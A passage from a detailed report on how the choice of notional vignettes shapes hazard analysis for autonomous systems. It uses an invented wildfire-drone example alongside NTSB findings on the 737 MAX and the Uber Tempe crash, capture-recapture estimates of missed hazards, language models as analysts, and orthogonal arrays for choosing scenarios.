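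A vignette can also miss hazards by ending too soon. The baseline stops when an aircraft starts mapping the reopened stretch, with all four still in the air. If they took off together, they will run low on energy at about the same time and return to the same landing site. Two might arrive at once (H-1), or one might have to wait until it has too little energy left to land safely (H-3). Extending the vignette by twenty minutes would reveal both hazards. The writer ended it earlier because the fire service had asked about the tanker, which had already left.

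### Operators who do what the designers expect

Writers also tend to give a vignette an operator who notices problems promptly and responds correctly. Reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describe two cases in which engineers relied on such an operator. Neither case involved a notional vignette in the strict sense, since one concerned a hazard assessment with simulator tests and the other the design of driving software. In both, the situation the engineers assumed did not include the one that later occurred.

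The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concerns the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS moved the aircraft's stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from one of two sensors. On both accident flights, one sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

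Boeing had identified this hazard in advance, and its assessment included MCAS operating without cause and moving the stabiliser as far as it could. To see how pilots would respond, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that the test was about the pilots' response "regardless of underlying cause", so it did not simulate a sensor fault.

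But on the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to make sense of these warnings while the nose kept dropping. Boeing's assessment had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately and follow the procedure they had learned. Official guidance allowed these assumptions. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions on either accident flight, or on an earlier flight that had the same fault but landed safely.

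The NTSB criticised the assessment for not considering how several simultaneous alerts might affect a pilot's response. It recommended that manufacturers who assume an immediate and correct response should first consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which were a matter for the continuing investigations.

Leaving out the cause made Boeing's test narrower, because it also left out the cause's other effects. It probably seemed to make the test more general, since the result would apply whatever had set off MCAS. Vignette writers can make the same mistake by writing only "the radio link fails". If the link fails because of a power cut at the command post, the operator may also lose the live map and the radio to the tanker. A writer who names the cause can trace its other effects.

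The second case is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software hit her. The NTSB found that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Several features of the design together caused this delay. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. The danger therefore came from the combination of a crossing outside a crosswalk and a failure to recognise her as a pedestrian,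 a failure that was more likely with somebody pushing a bicycle.

Uber's emergency plan depended on the operator in the driver's seat. When the software detected that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. The operator was watching a television programme on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. A vignette of the same crossing with an attentive operator might well have ended with the car stopping safely, and the analyst could have concluded that the design was adequate.

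Investigators choose cases because something has gone wrong, so we cannot tell from the two accidents how often leaving out a condition leads to harm. Designers also leave out many conditions that never matter. But neither of the conditions left out in these cases was unusual. Uber's operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

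### Why past accidents are a narrow guide

An analyst who has recently seen a particular kind of accident will tend to write vignettes about it. The University of York guidance treats experience of a similar project as a benefit because it helps analysts choose a method and "see" hazards. The same experience can also lead them to pay less attention to anything the earlier project did not include.

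In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber test vehicles while the software was driving. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle, usually from behind. In two, the test vehicle hit a bollard or a parked car. The only pedestrians mentioned are in the remaining two incidents, where they vandalised a stationary car. Ten years of crash records for the part of the road where the crash happened contained no injuries to pedestrians either. An analyst who based vignettes on these records would have written mostly about rear-end collisions.

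The useful information was in the operators' memories of uneventful drives. After the crash, Uber changed the software so it could anticipate people crossing outside a crosswalk. Anyone writing vignettes for a self-driving car would now think to include such a person, but may be no more likely to notice what else they have left out.

### Whether text and diagrams lead to different hazards

People may notice different hazards from the same facts about a system, depending on how those facts are presented. Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, asked people who were not safety experts to find hazards in a simple control system. Some worked from system diagrams and others from textual use cases, which describe in numbered steps how someone uses the system for a task. A use case is drier than a vignette, but both describe a sequence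 of events.

The diagrams were better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, perhaps because a diagram shows equipment even if nobody touches it during the task, while a text mentions only what its steps require. For every other kind of hazard, the text was as good or better. Stålhane and Sindre also concluded that the way information is presented matters, since it may lead analysts towards some hazards and away from others. In an earlier experiment in the same series, text was better for finding mistakes in operating a system, and diagrams of the messages inside the system were better for finding internal faults.

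*An Empirical Evaluation about Using Models to Improve Preliminary Safety Analysis* (Vilela, 2020) reused the train control system. Twelve engineering students all received a diagram of it. Six also received a text about an operator entering a train's schedule, and the other six received the same task as a process diagram, with a lane for each participant in the task. The process diagram group listed about 69 percent more hazards, but with six people in each group this could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). The text group listed more hazards related to people's health, and the process diagram group listed more related to equipment failure and the weather.

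Some of the students named accidents that had nothing to do with scheduling, such as a collision with a wild animal, a broken rail or a fuel leak. They were supplying conditions that the material had left open, which is encouraging because it shows that even novices look beyond what they are given. But the dangers they added are familiar ones on any railway. An unusual combination such as LS-6 would be much harder for them to think of.

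Prompts can also direct attention. *Hazard boilerplates in safety analysis*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, reports an experiment in which a list of ways people fail was better than system diagrams for helping students find hazards related to operators. An analyst with such a list might have asked what happens if the tanker pilot's call is ambiguous, even without the word "leaving" in the vignette.

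These experiments changed the form of the material but kept the story the same. No published experiment appears to have varied only the vignette while keeping the system, the method and the analysts the same. Using the same people for every version would be difficult, because analysts who had read about the helicopter in one version would remember it when analysing the next. Researchers could instead assign similar analysts at random to different versions. For example, half could receive the baseline wildfire text and half the lost-link version, with the same control structure and the same training in STPA.

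If the table above is right, analysts with the lost-link version should rarely find LS-1. If they find it about as often as analysts with the other versions, then analysts pay less attention to the text than assumed here, and the choice of vignette matters less. A vignette keeps analysts from finding a hazard only if they keep to the story, and nobody has measured how many do.

Volvo did something similar using simulation instead of analysts. It simulated what the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during its tests, would have done at Tempe. According to the NTSB, Volvo kept the car's position and speed fixed and tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. A change in detail that a vignette's writer might consider trivial can therefore decide whether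 there is a collision. The simulation does not show whether an analyst would have thought of any of the 20 variations.

### Whether it helps to start from losses

A defender of STPA might reply that the choice of vignette matters less for a method that starts from losses, because analysts don't need a vignette about a tanker to know that aircraft should not collide.

The reply is largely right about the hazards themselves. H-1 stays on the list in every version of the wildfire vignette, and the findings that Johnson and colleagues obtained without a mission also support the reply. But the vignette still has some influence here, as when it affected how serious H-2, the out-of-date map, was.

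The reply is much weaker for loss scenarios and requirements, as the table shows. In the 737 MAX case, for example, Boeing started from the right hazard, but its analysis left out the situation in which pilots would meet it. That situation also affected how serious the hazard seemed. Boeing assumed pilots would respond in time, so it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and the class determined how strict the safety requirements would be.

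Boeing was not using STPA, so the case does not directly test the method. An analyst following STPA would have had to ask why a pilot might fail to stop the movement, and a natural answer is that the pilot is dealing with several other alerts. We cannot know whether a particular team would have thought of it.

Starting from losses helps with conditions that the vignette leaves open. An analyst who has H-1 in mind can read the baseline, ask what other aircraft might be near a wildfire, and quickly think of the helicopter. Starting from losses helps less with conditions that the vignette excludes, because the analyst has been told that the link is good and the tanker is on time.

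The team can use the hazards to challenge those statements too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest that people reviewing a safety argument build a counter-case that tries to refute it. For each hazard, the team could find the sentences in the vignette that rule it out and ask what would happen if each were false. In the baseline, the tanker pilot "radios the operator that the tanker is leaving". If the pilot forgets to call, the stretch stays closed, no aircraft maps it and the images of it grow old. The operator would not receive a warning, because the one the team has already required applies only to open stretches with no aircraft.

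## How far the findings depend on the analysts and the method

Two teams can find different hazards in the same vignette because their experience and methods differ. If the differences are large, the hazards identified for the fire service in the invented wildfire example depend on its choice of analysts as well as its choice of vignette.

The most useful evidence comes from healthcare, where researchers have asked separate groups to look for risks in the same clinic or hospital procedure. Researchers can also check the groups' findings against clinic and hospital records of what went wrong, but no such records exist for a system that has not been built.

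### Two workshops on one clinic

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. The other used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), in which participants list the ways each step could fail and score them for likelihood and severity.

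Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both workshops took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The SWIFT workshop lasted two hours and the HFMEA workshop six hours.

The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Two researchers compared the lists and found a full match for 17 of the SWIFT risks, a partial match for 11 and no match for 33. They found no match for 42 of the HFMEA risks. The groups did not agree any better about the most serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further, and none of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so analysts' confidence in a list is a poor guide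 to whether it is complete.

The two groups differed in their members, method and time, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test that kept the method the same. Two hospital teams each analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), the general method from which HFMEA comes. They described the process in much the same way, and each identified 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared in both analyses. The method cannot explain this difference, but local practice may explain some of it, because the teams worked at different hospitals.

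### What both groups missed

Interviews and investigations of past incidents at the warfarin clinic had pointed to poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem. Both workshops largely missed it. Potts and colleagues blame the shared diagram, which covered only the tasks the clinic controlled. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples.

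A vignette, like the diagram, can lead different teams to miss the same thing. If it leaves out the tanker pilot, two teams may both overlook the radio call, and the omission will be harder to notice because they agree.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the two antibiotic teams' findings against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. Neither team of experienced hospital staff had listed omitted doses, although they are one of the simplest things that can go wrong with a medicine.

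The exact percentages probably do not carry over to autonomous systems. The healthcare groups knew their work from daily experience, while nobody has yet operated the wildfire aircraft. Analysts of a new system might disagree more, because they have to imagine more of it, or less, because they all start from the same short text. Analysts using the healthcare methods also go through a process step by step and consider how each step could fail, whereas those using STPA start from losses and examine control. But the results are still a good reason to doubt that a structured method makes teams interchangeable.

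### The Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation of STPA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA that included comparisons with real safety events. The participants were about 20 experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*).

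The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety assessments. The project then compared their findings with the original assessments and with flaws discovered in operation. Neither the experts nor the original teams knew about these flaws when they did their analyses, which matters because anyone who has read about an accident can easily "find" its cause.

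According to the report, the experts found real flaws that the original teams had missed. In the closing surveys, more than two-thirds of respondents to each question agreed on the answer. Everyone who answered said that STPA was a better way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most also believed it would identify the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice does, but they already knew what those problems were.

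The surveys record the experts' conclusions, but the report gives no count of the flaws they found, the flaws they missed or their mistaken warnings. The choice of events also favours STPA. If a flaw comes to light after approval, the standard assessment failed to remove it, so the comparison can show what STPA adds but not what it would miss. The missing counts matter more because Thomas is a leading developer of STPA and Van Houdt was also one of the project's sponsors, although neither fact makes the findings wrong.

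The report also summarises about 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation, including some more direct comparisons. In one that Thomas presented in 2020, separate groups of professionals applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to a cooling system without knowing about its real incidents. Only those using STPA identified the design flaws behind the incidents.

In another case, engineers used STPA on an aircraft engine control system after two years of flight tests and found a potentially catastrophic flaw that the standard process had missed. Others later used the same system to test people with ordinary STPA training, who "consistently" identified the flaw. It is encouraging that the result did not seem to depend on the analyst, but the summary gives no figures, and people who all find one serious flaw may still differ about everything else.

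Thomas and Van Houdt themselves expect the findings to depend on the analysts. They say that an STPA team typically needs an expert facilitator, usually someone with years of experience on large projects, and has limited success without one. A fire service that hires a team new to STPA should therefore not expect the results that the FAA's experts reported.

A single team's list of hazards can't show how many the team missed. In *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) identified 22 hazards in a car's automatic braking system and concluded that STPA was effective. They also suggested that it might help analysts with limited experience to identify a complete set of catastrophic hazards. But they had no second list to compare with theirs, so a reader can't tell whether they found nearly all of the hazards or half of them.

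### Matching two lists of hazards

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, propose using a second hazard list to measure how well analysts have done. They were able to compare two lists because the UK Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to compete for the same equipment. Both contractors worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and they spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the competition, and a second auditor did so at the end without seeing the first auditor's results.

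Matching the two contractors' hazard lists takes judgement. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" look like the same hazard, but the second could also refer to noise that reveals a position to the enemy. One contractor's "Human error" corresponded to three entries on the other's list: a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. Some hazards had no counterpart. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

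At the halfway point, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, not counting those for some optional features that the Ministry later abandoned. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the lists had matured, which is plausible, but the second auditor may also have been more willing to call two entries a match. The Ministry used the comparison to tell the winning contractor about hazards it might have missed.

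The contractors identified 35 of the same hazards but gave the same severity to only 23 of them. For two others, one contractor wrote "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the discrepancies came from differences between their designs; for instance, one design used more toxic materials.

### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

With two lists, analysts can also estimate how many hazards are on neither. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them and release them, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

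Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all hazards, its 40 are two-thirds of a total of 60.

Caseley and colleagues use this simple calculation. Potts and colleagues use a version by the statistician Chapman that adjusts for small numbers. If *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of shared hazards, the estimated total is:

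*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two teams, this gives 41 × 31 / 21 − 1, or about 60. So roughly ten hazards remain undiscovered, although the formula does not show what they are.

The table applies Chapman's formula to the comparisons above.

| Comparison | Length of each list | Shared | Known in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin clinic | 61 and 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
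| Antibiotics in two hospitals | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 144 |
| Defence contractors, halfway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 67 |
| Defence contractors, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The estimates are less precise than they look. The figure of 190 for the clinic counts each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches in full would lower the estimate to about 150, and excluding them would raise it to about 260.

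The formula also assumes that the two teams find hazards independently, so that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Teams that read the same vignette break this assumption, because the text makes the same hazards easy for both to find. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the baseline wildfire vignette allows for 150 loss scenarios. Of these, 50 are strongly suggested by the text, and each team finds 80 percent of them. The other 100 are obscure, and each team finds 10 percent of them. On average, each team lists 50 scenarios, of which 33 are on both lists, so the teams find 67 different scenarios between them. The formula gives an estimated total of about 76, which implies that the teams missed about nine scenarios, when they actually missed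 83.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if two methods direct their users to different kinds of hazard, because the lists then overlap too little. The clinic's estimate may be affected by both problems, since the groups shared a diagram but used different methods.

No version of the formula can count the hazards that a vignette excludes. For example, the baseline wildfire vignette rules out a lost radio link, so teams that keep to the text cannot find LS-3, in which an aircraft flies home across the closed stretch. Two such teams could produce identical lists, and the formula would give zero as the number of missing hazards.

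The fire service can therefore take a large gap between the known and estimated totals as a reason to keep looking, but it shouldn't stop just because the gap is small.

### Language models as analysts

A large language model is a tempting substitute for a second team of people because it is less expensive and can quickly do the repetitive writing that STPA involves. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the aircraft braking example from the STPA handbook, including its control diagram and lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios.

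A group of people familiar with STPA then judged each item. They marked 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless, and five as incorrect. They marked 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

The judges appear to have been generous. The input included some hazards from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios were about these unrelated hazards. The judges accepted all 22, including one in which a satellite communication error prevents data collection, which is irrelevant to the design of aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues argue that such scenarios can still be valid, because a loss scenario need only link to a hazard. They also acknowledge that the model's training data may have included the handbook.

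Even with stricter judges, the rate of acceptable items would not measure omissions, because it is calculated only from the items the model produced. A model could describe the collision with the tanker in 50 acceptable ways and score 100 percent, yet omit the operator who forgets the closed stretch at a shift handover. To measure omissions, researchers need a separate list of the hazards the model should have found.

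In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare nine models' answers with those of certified engineers. They collected 3,000 cases from the car industry and set 1,000 aside for testing. Every case involves the same malfunction, in which a car produces unintended drive force. The input describes the manoeuvre, road, weather, traffic and speeds, much like a very short vignette. The models had to describe what could happen and who would be at risk.

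The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They did much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation, with a best score of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues traced many of the failures to descriptions that left out critical details of the scenario. This is a serious weakness in vignette analysis, because the analyst has to notice what those details make possible. However, the scoring penalises sound answers that differ from the engineers', and newer models may do better.

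The number of items produced is no better a measure for models than it was for people. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran an STPA tool with models from five vendors and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The tool makes the model consider all four types of unsafe control action for every command, but the model still has to generate the contexts. Measured agreement between two models depended heavily on the matching rule. It was 43 to 61 percentage points higher when software compared meanings than when it compared words.

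### Models beside human teams

These studies do not show whether a model would find hazards that a human team misses. The closest large comparison comes from security testing, in which people look for weaknesses in computer systems. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 40 testers in 20 matched pairs, with one member of each pair allowed to use a language model. The two groups shared 46 findings. Another 58 came only from testers with a model, and 16 came only from testers without one, including 11 in the two most serious categories. The models helped considerably, but a manager who relied only on the testers with models would have missed some serious weaknesses. The comparison with hazard analysis is imperfect because a tester can often confirm a weakness by exploiting it, but nobody can confirm a hazard in the wildfire system by flying it.

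Adding a second model may not help as much as adding a second person. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compares models and experts who assessed the limitations of cancer research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while the experts generally named different ones. If the same happens with hazards, the lists from two models will overlap too much, and a capture-recapture estimate based on them will be too low.

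The order in which people and models work may also affect the findings. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that analysts who read a model's list first will think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard they think of that isn't on it. The argument draws on research into how people use automation, but the paper's figures for safety analysis are estimates, not measurements. Siddique describes several arrangements that would limit these effects, including one in which people and the model work separately until a lead analyst combines their results.

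People could also finish their own analysis before asking a model what they missed. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes work done in roughly this order. Medical physicists, software developers and other specialists each used a model of their choice to look for failures that earlier studies of a medical system had not captured. For the wildfire system, the human team would keep a dated copy of its list before anyone consults a model, so that the fire service can see what the team and the model each contributed.

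## How to choose a set of vignettes

No single version of the wildfire vignette could include all six loss scenarios, so the team needs several versions and a reason for choosing them. Each vignette sets every condition at one level, so it covers one combination out of many. The team's log lists four conditions with three levels each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. That is probably more than the fire service would pay to have analysed, and a real system has far more than four conditions that matter.

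### Waugh's proposal

Waugh accepts that nobody can test every possible scenario, and proposes choosing them with the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that deals with which combinations of settings to try when there are too many to try them all. The proposal has five steps:

1. The requirements of the scenario become factors, meaning things to vary. For the wildfire team, these are the four conditions in its log.
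2. A set of rules keeps each scenario consistent. One rule might be that tankers do not fly after dark.
3. An orthogonal design sets the level of every factor in every scenario.
4. The team measures something about each scenario, such as its complexity. Waugh suggests counting the forces in it. The wildfire team could count the people and aircraft that the operator has to keep track of.
5. Writers turn each row of the design into a specific scenario.

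Waugh only sketches the idea and leaves testing it on a toy example for later work. The invented wildfire log is about the right size for such a test.

The third step needs an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of levels from any two columns appears equally often. *Achievement of Minimized Combinatorial Test Suite for Configuration-Aware Software Functional Testing* (2019) shows that nine rows are enough for four factors at three levels. The nine invented vignettes below follow such an array. The team assigned the levels so that its baseline appears as V2.

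| | Radio link | Visibility | Other traffic | Operator load | Episode to play through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Good | Clear | None | Two tasks | A new flight plan waits for approval while the operator answers a ground crew |
| V2 | Good | Smoke | Scheduled tanker | One task | The baseline |
| V3 | Good | Smoke at night | Unscheduled helicopter | Shift handover | The helicopter pilot calls while one operator is briefing the next |
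| V4 | Intermittent | Clear | Scheduled tanker | Shift handover | One aircraft misses the order to clear the stretch, and the new operator does not know |
| V5 | Intermittent | Smoke | Unscheduled helicopter | Two tasks | The operator closes a stretch late, and only some aircraft receive the order |
| V6 | Intermittent | Smoke at night | None | One task | Parts of the map stop updating, and the crews cannot check them by eye |
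| V7 | Lost | Clear | Unscheduled helicopter | One task | All four aircraft fly home across the helicopter's approach |
| V8 | Lost | Smoke | None | Shift handover | The new operator takes over a map that has stopped updating |
| V9 | Lost | Smoke at night | Scheduled tanker | Two tasks | The aircraft fly home as the tanker arrives, while the operator is talking to a ground crew |

Three of the nine vignettes have no other traffic. With no tanker or helicopter to consider, the analysts are more likely to examine the out-of-date map (H-2) and the aircraft that run short of energy (H-3). A team choosing by instinct would probably have skipped these three vignettes as dull.

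### What nine vignettes include

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 54 combinations. Each of the nine vignettes in this array contains six of them, and none repeats, so together the vignettes cover all 54. If a hazard requires two particular levels, such as a lost link and a tanker, one of the vignettes has both.

The array is much less likely to include a hazard that needs three conditions. Any three conditions have 27 combinations of levels, and only nine of these appear, so the chance is one in three. LS-6, in which old positions misdirect a helicopter pilot, needs a lost link, a helicopter and a shift handover. V7 has the lost link and the helicopter but no handover, so the set misses LS-6. The team could have assigned the levels so that the set included both LS-6 and the baseline, but only because it already knew about LS-6. An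 array that includes every combination of levels for any three conditions needs 27 rows.

The team could instead choose nine vignettes by starting from the baseline and changing one condition at a time, which gives the baseline and eight variations. Or it could draw nine of the 81 combinations at random, with replacement. A given pair of levels has a one in nine chance of appearing in each draw, so nine draws include it with probability 1 − (8/9)<sup>9</sup>, or about 65 percent. For a given combination of three levels, the probability is 1 − (26/27)<sup>9</sup>, or about 29 percent.

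| Nine vignettes chosen by | Pairs of levels included | Combinations of three included |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal array | All | 33% |
| Random draws (on average) | 65% | 29% |
| Changing one condition at a time | 56% | 26% |

For combinations of three, then, the array is barely better than random selection. Changing one condition at a time includes the fewest combinations of both sizes, but if one of those vignettes reveals a new hazard, the team knows which change mattered. Every vignette in the array except the baseline differs from the baseline in three conditions, so after finding a hazard the team has to restore them one by one to see which ones the hazard depends on.

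Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a typical hazard. The best evidence comes from software failures. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), research on real systems found that testing all pairs would detect 70 percent of faults and testing all combinations of three would detect 90 percent. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore warns that pairs are not enough. NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that nobody has found a failure that involves more than six factors.

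These figures are encouraging, but they may not carry over to hazards. Software fails visibly when a tester runs the right combination, but an analyst can read the right vignette and still miss the danger. Many hazards also depend on details that aren't factors. For example, LS-1 depends on the pilot's use of the word "leaving", which isn't in any column of the table.

### Impossible rows and the order of events

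If the service's tankers don't fly after dark, V9 is impossible, but deleting it would remove five pairs of levels that are possible. V9 is the only vignette with both a lost link and a tanker, which are the conditions for LS-3, where an aircraft flies home across the closed stretch.

To keep them, the team replaces V9 with two vignettes, which brings the set to ten. Both have a lost link and an operator with two tasks. One takes place in smoke at night with no other traffic, and the other in daytime smoke with a scheduled tanker. A table like this, which includes every possible pair at least once but may repeat some, is called a covering array. Software can generate one that excludes a given list of forbidden combinations.

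Covering arrays also allow conditions to have different numbers of levels. The team could therefore split "other traffic" into two yes-or-no conditions, one for a tanker and one for a helicopter, so that both can appear in the same vignette. This raises the number of combinations from 81 to 108, but nine vignettes can still include every pair if no combinations are excluded.

The rows of an array like this do not specify the order of events. LS-6 arises only if the link fails before the operators change over. If they change over first, the new operator sees the link fail and knows that the positions on the screen are old. The helicopter's arrival is a third event, which makes six possible orders. When the writer plays the episode through, it is worth trying at least the reverse order.

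### Conditions that nobody listed

An array can only combine the conditions on the list, so it can help find unknown dangerous combinations of those conditions but not factors that nobody has identified. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), also distinguishes these two sources of unknown dangerous scenarios.

Analysts can look for missing factors by going through the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work. The review describes a model from the German research project PEGASUS that sorts the conditions for a car into six layers: the road; fixed infrastructure and traffic rules; temporary changes to the first two layers; moving objects; the environment; and communication. Zhang and colleagues add a layer for the vehicle's internal state and its driver.

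The wildfire team's conditions fit four of these seven layers: other traffic falls under moving objects, visibility under the environment, the radio link under communication, and operator load under the driver. The other three layers are empty. For aircraft, they would cover terrain and landing sites, fixed obstacles and airspace rules, and temporary changes. When considering temporary changes, somebody might ask what happens if the fire reaches the landing site during a flight, since every aircraft that loses its link would then return to a burning site.

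*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the approach to AI systems in general. Its categories are the application, the users and other people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through every category and subcategory, including those that do not look risky, and consider how they interact. In one example, a skin cancer detection program misses cancer in patients with darker skin because the training images did not represent them properly. An assessor who considered medical use, training data and race separately could easily overlook this.

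Some of Khlaaf's categories have little to do with wildfires but can still be useful prompts. For example, the list of protected characteristics includes language, which might lead the team to ask about a tanker crew on loan from another country, who could use or understand the word "leaving" differently.

Khlaaf illustrates the method with three hazards but does not test whether it finds more than analysts would find without it. The method also depends on the list of categories, which someone has to write, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method for defining an operational design domain completely.

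### From words to numbers

Even a condition on the list can hide a hazard, because each level covers a range. "Smoke" could mean that a pilot sees for two kilometres or for two hundred metres. Engineers who test automated cars therefore describe the same scenario in three degrees of detail, which *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) named functional, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is written in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables, each with a range, and sometimes adds probabilities or conditions that link the variables. A concrete scenario has one value for each variable, so that engineers can reproduce it in a simulator or on a test track.

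| | Example from Menzel and colleagues | Invented wildfire example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck round a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway | An aircraft leaves a stretch before a tanker arrives |
| Logical | Ranges for lane width, curve radius and the vehicles' positions, with the truck always ahead | Distance to fly: 0 to 3 km. Airspeed: 12 to 18 metres per second. Headwind: 0 to 12 metres per second |
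| Concrete | One value for each | 3 km, 15 metres per second, 10 metres per second |

A notional vignette is mostly a functional scenario with a few concrete values, such as the ten minutes' warning before the drop. Working through the other two forms can reveal a problem that is easy to miss in a verbal description. In the concrete wildfire scenario, the aircraft moves over the ground at only 5 metres per second, so it needs the full ten minutes to leave the stretch. With a slightly stronger headwind, it would still be there when the tanker arrived. Wind isn't in the team's log, and nobody had a reason to add it until they had to write down a speed.

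Zhang and colleagues point out that a logical scenario usually covers less than the functional scenario it was translated from, because nobody identifies every variable that matters. For example, once the wildfire scenario is reduced to a distance and two speeds, it no longer includes the case where an aircraft never receives the order.

The number of scenarios also grows quickly. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) cites a project on a vehicle whose only job was to protect roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The project combined every malfunction with every operating situation and obtained more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios.

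Graubohm and colleagues reduce the number of vignettes by grouping malfunctions that look the same from outside the car. They list nine kinds of fault, from poor lane detection to a defective wheel, that could each make a car swerve into oncoming traffic, and their analysts examine the swerve only once. This saves a lot of work, but it has the same weakness as Boeing's simulator test, which also left out the cause. A fault that makes a car swerve may also set off alarms or disable the brakes. Teams that group faults should return to each cause once they know which outward behaviour is dangerous.

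### What reviews say about searching for critical scenarios

When engineers have a logical scenario and a simulator, a computer can search for the dangerous values. It runs one concrete scenario, measures how close the vehicle came to harm, and uses the result to choose the next. A common measure is time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction. Zhang and colleagues warn that the choice of measure limits what the search can find. A search that measures only the distance ahead will miss collisions from the side.

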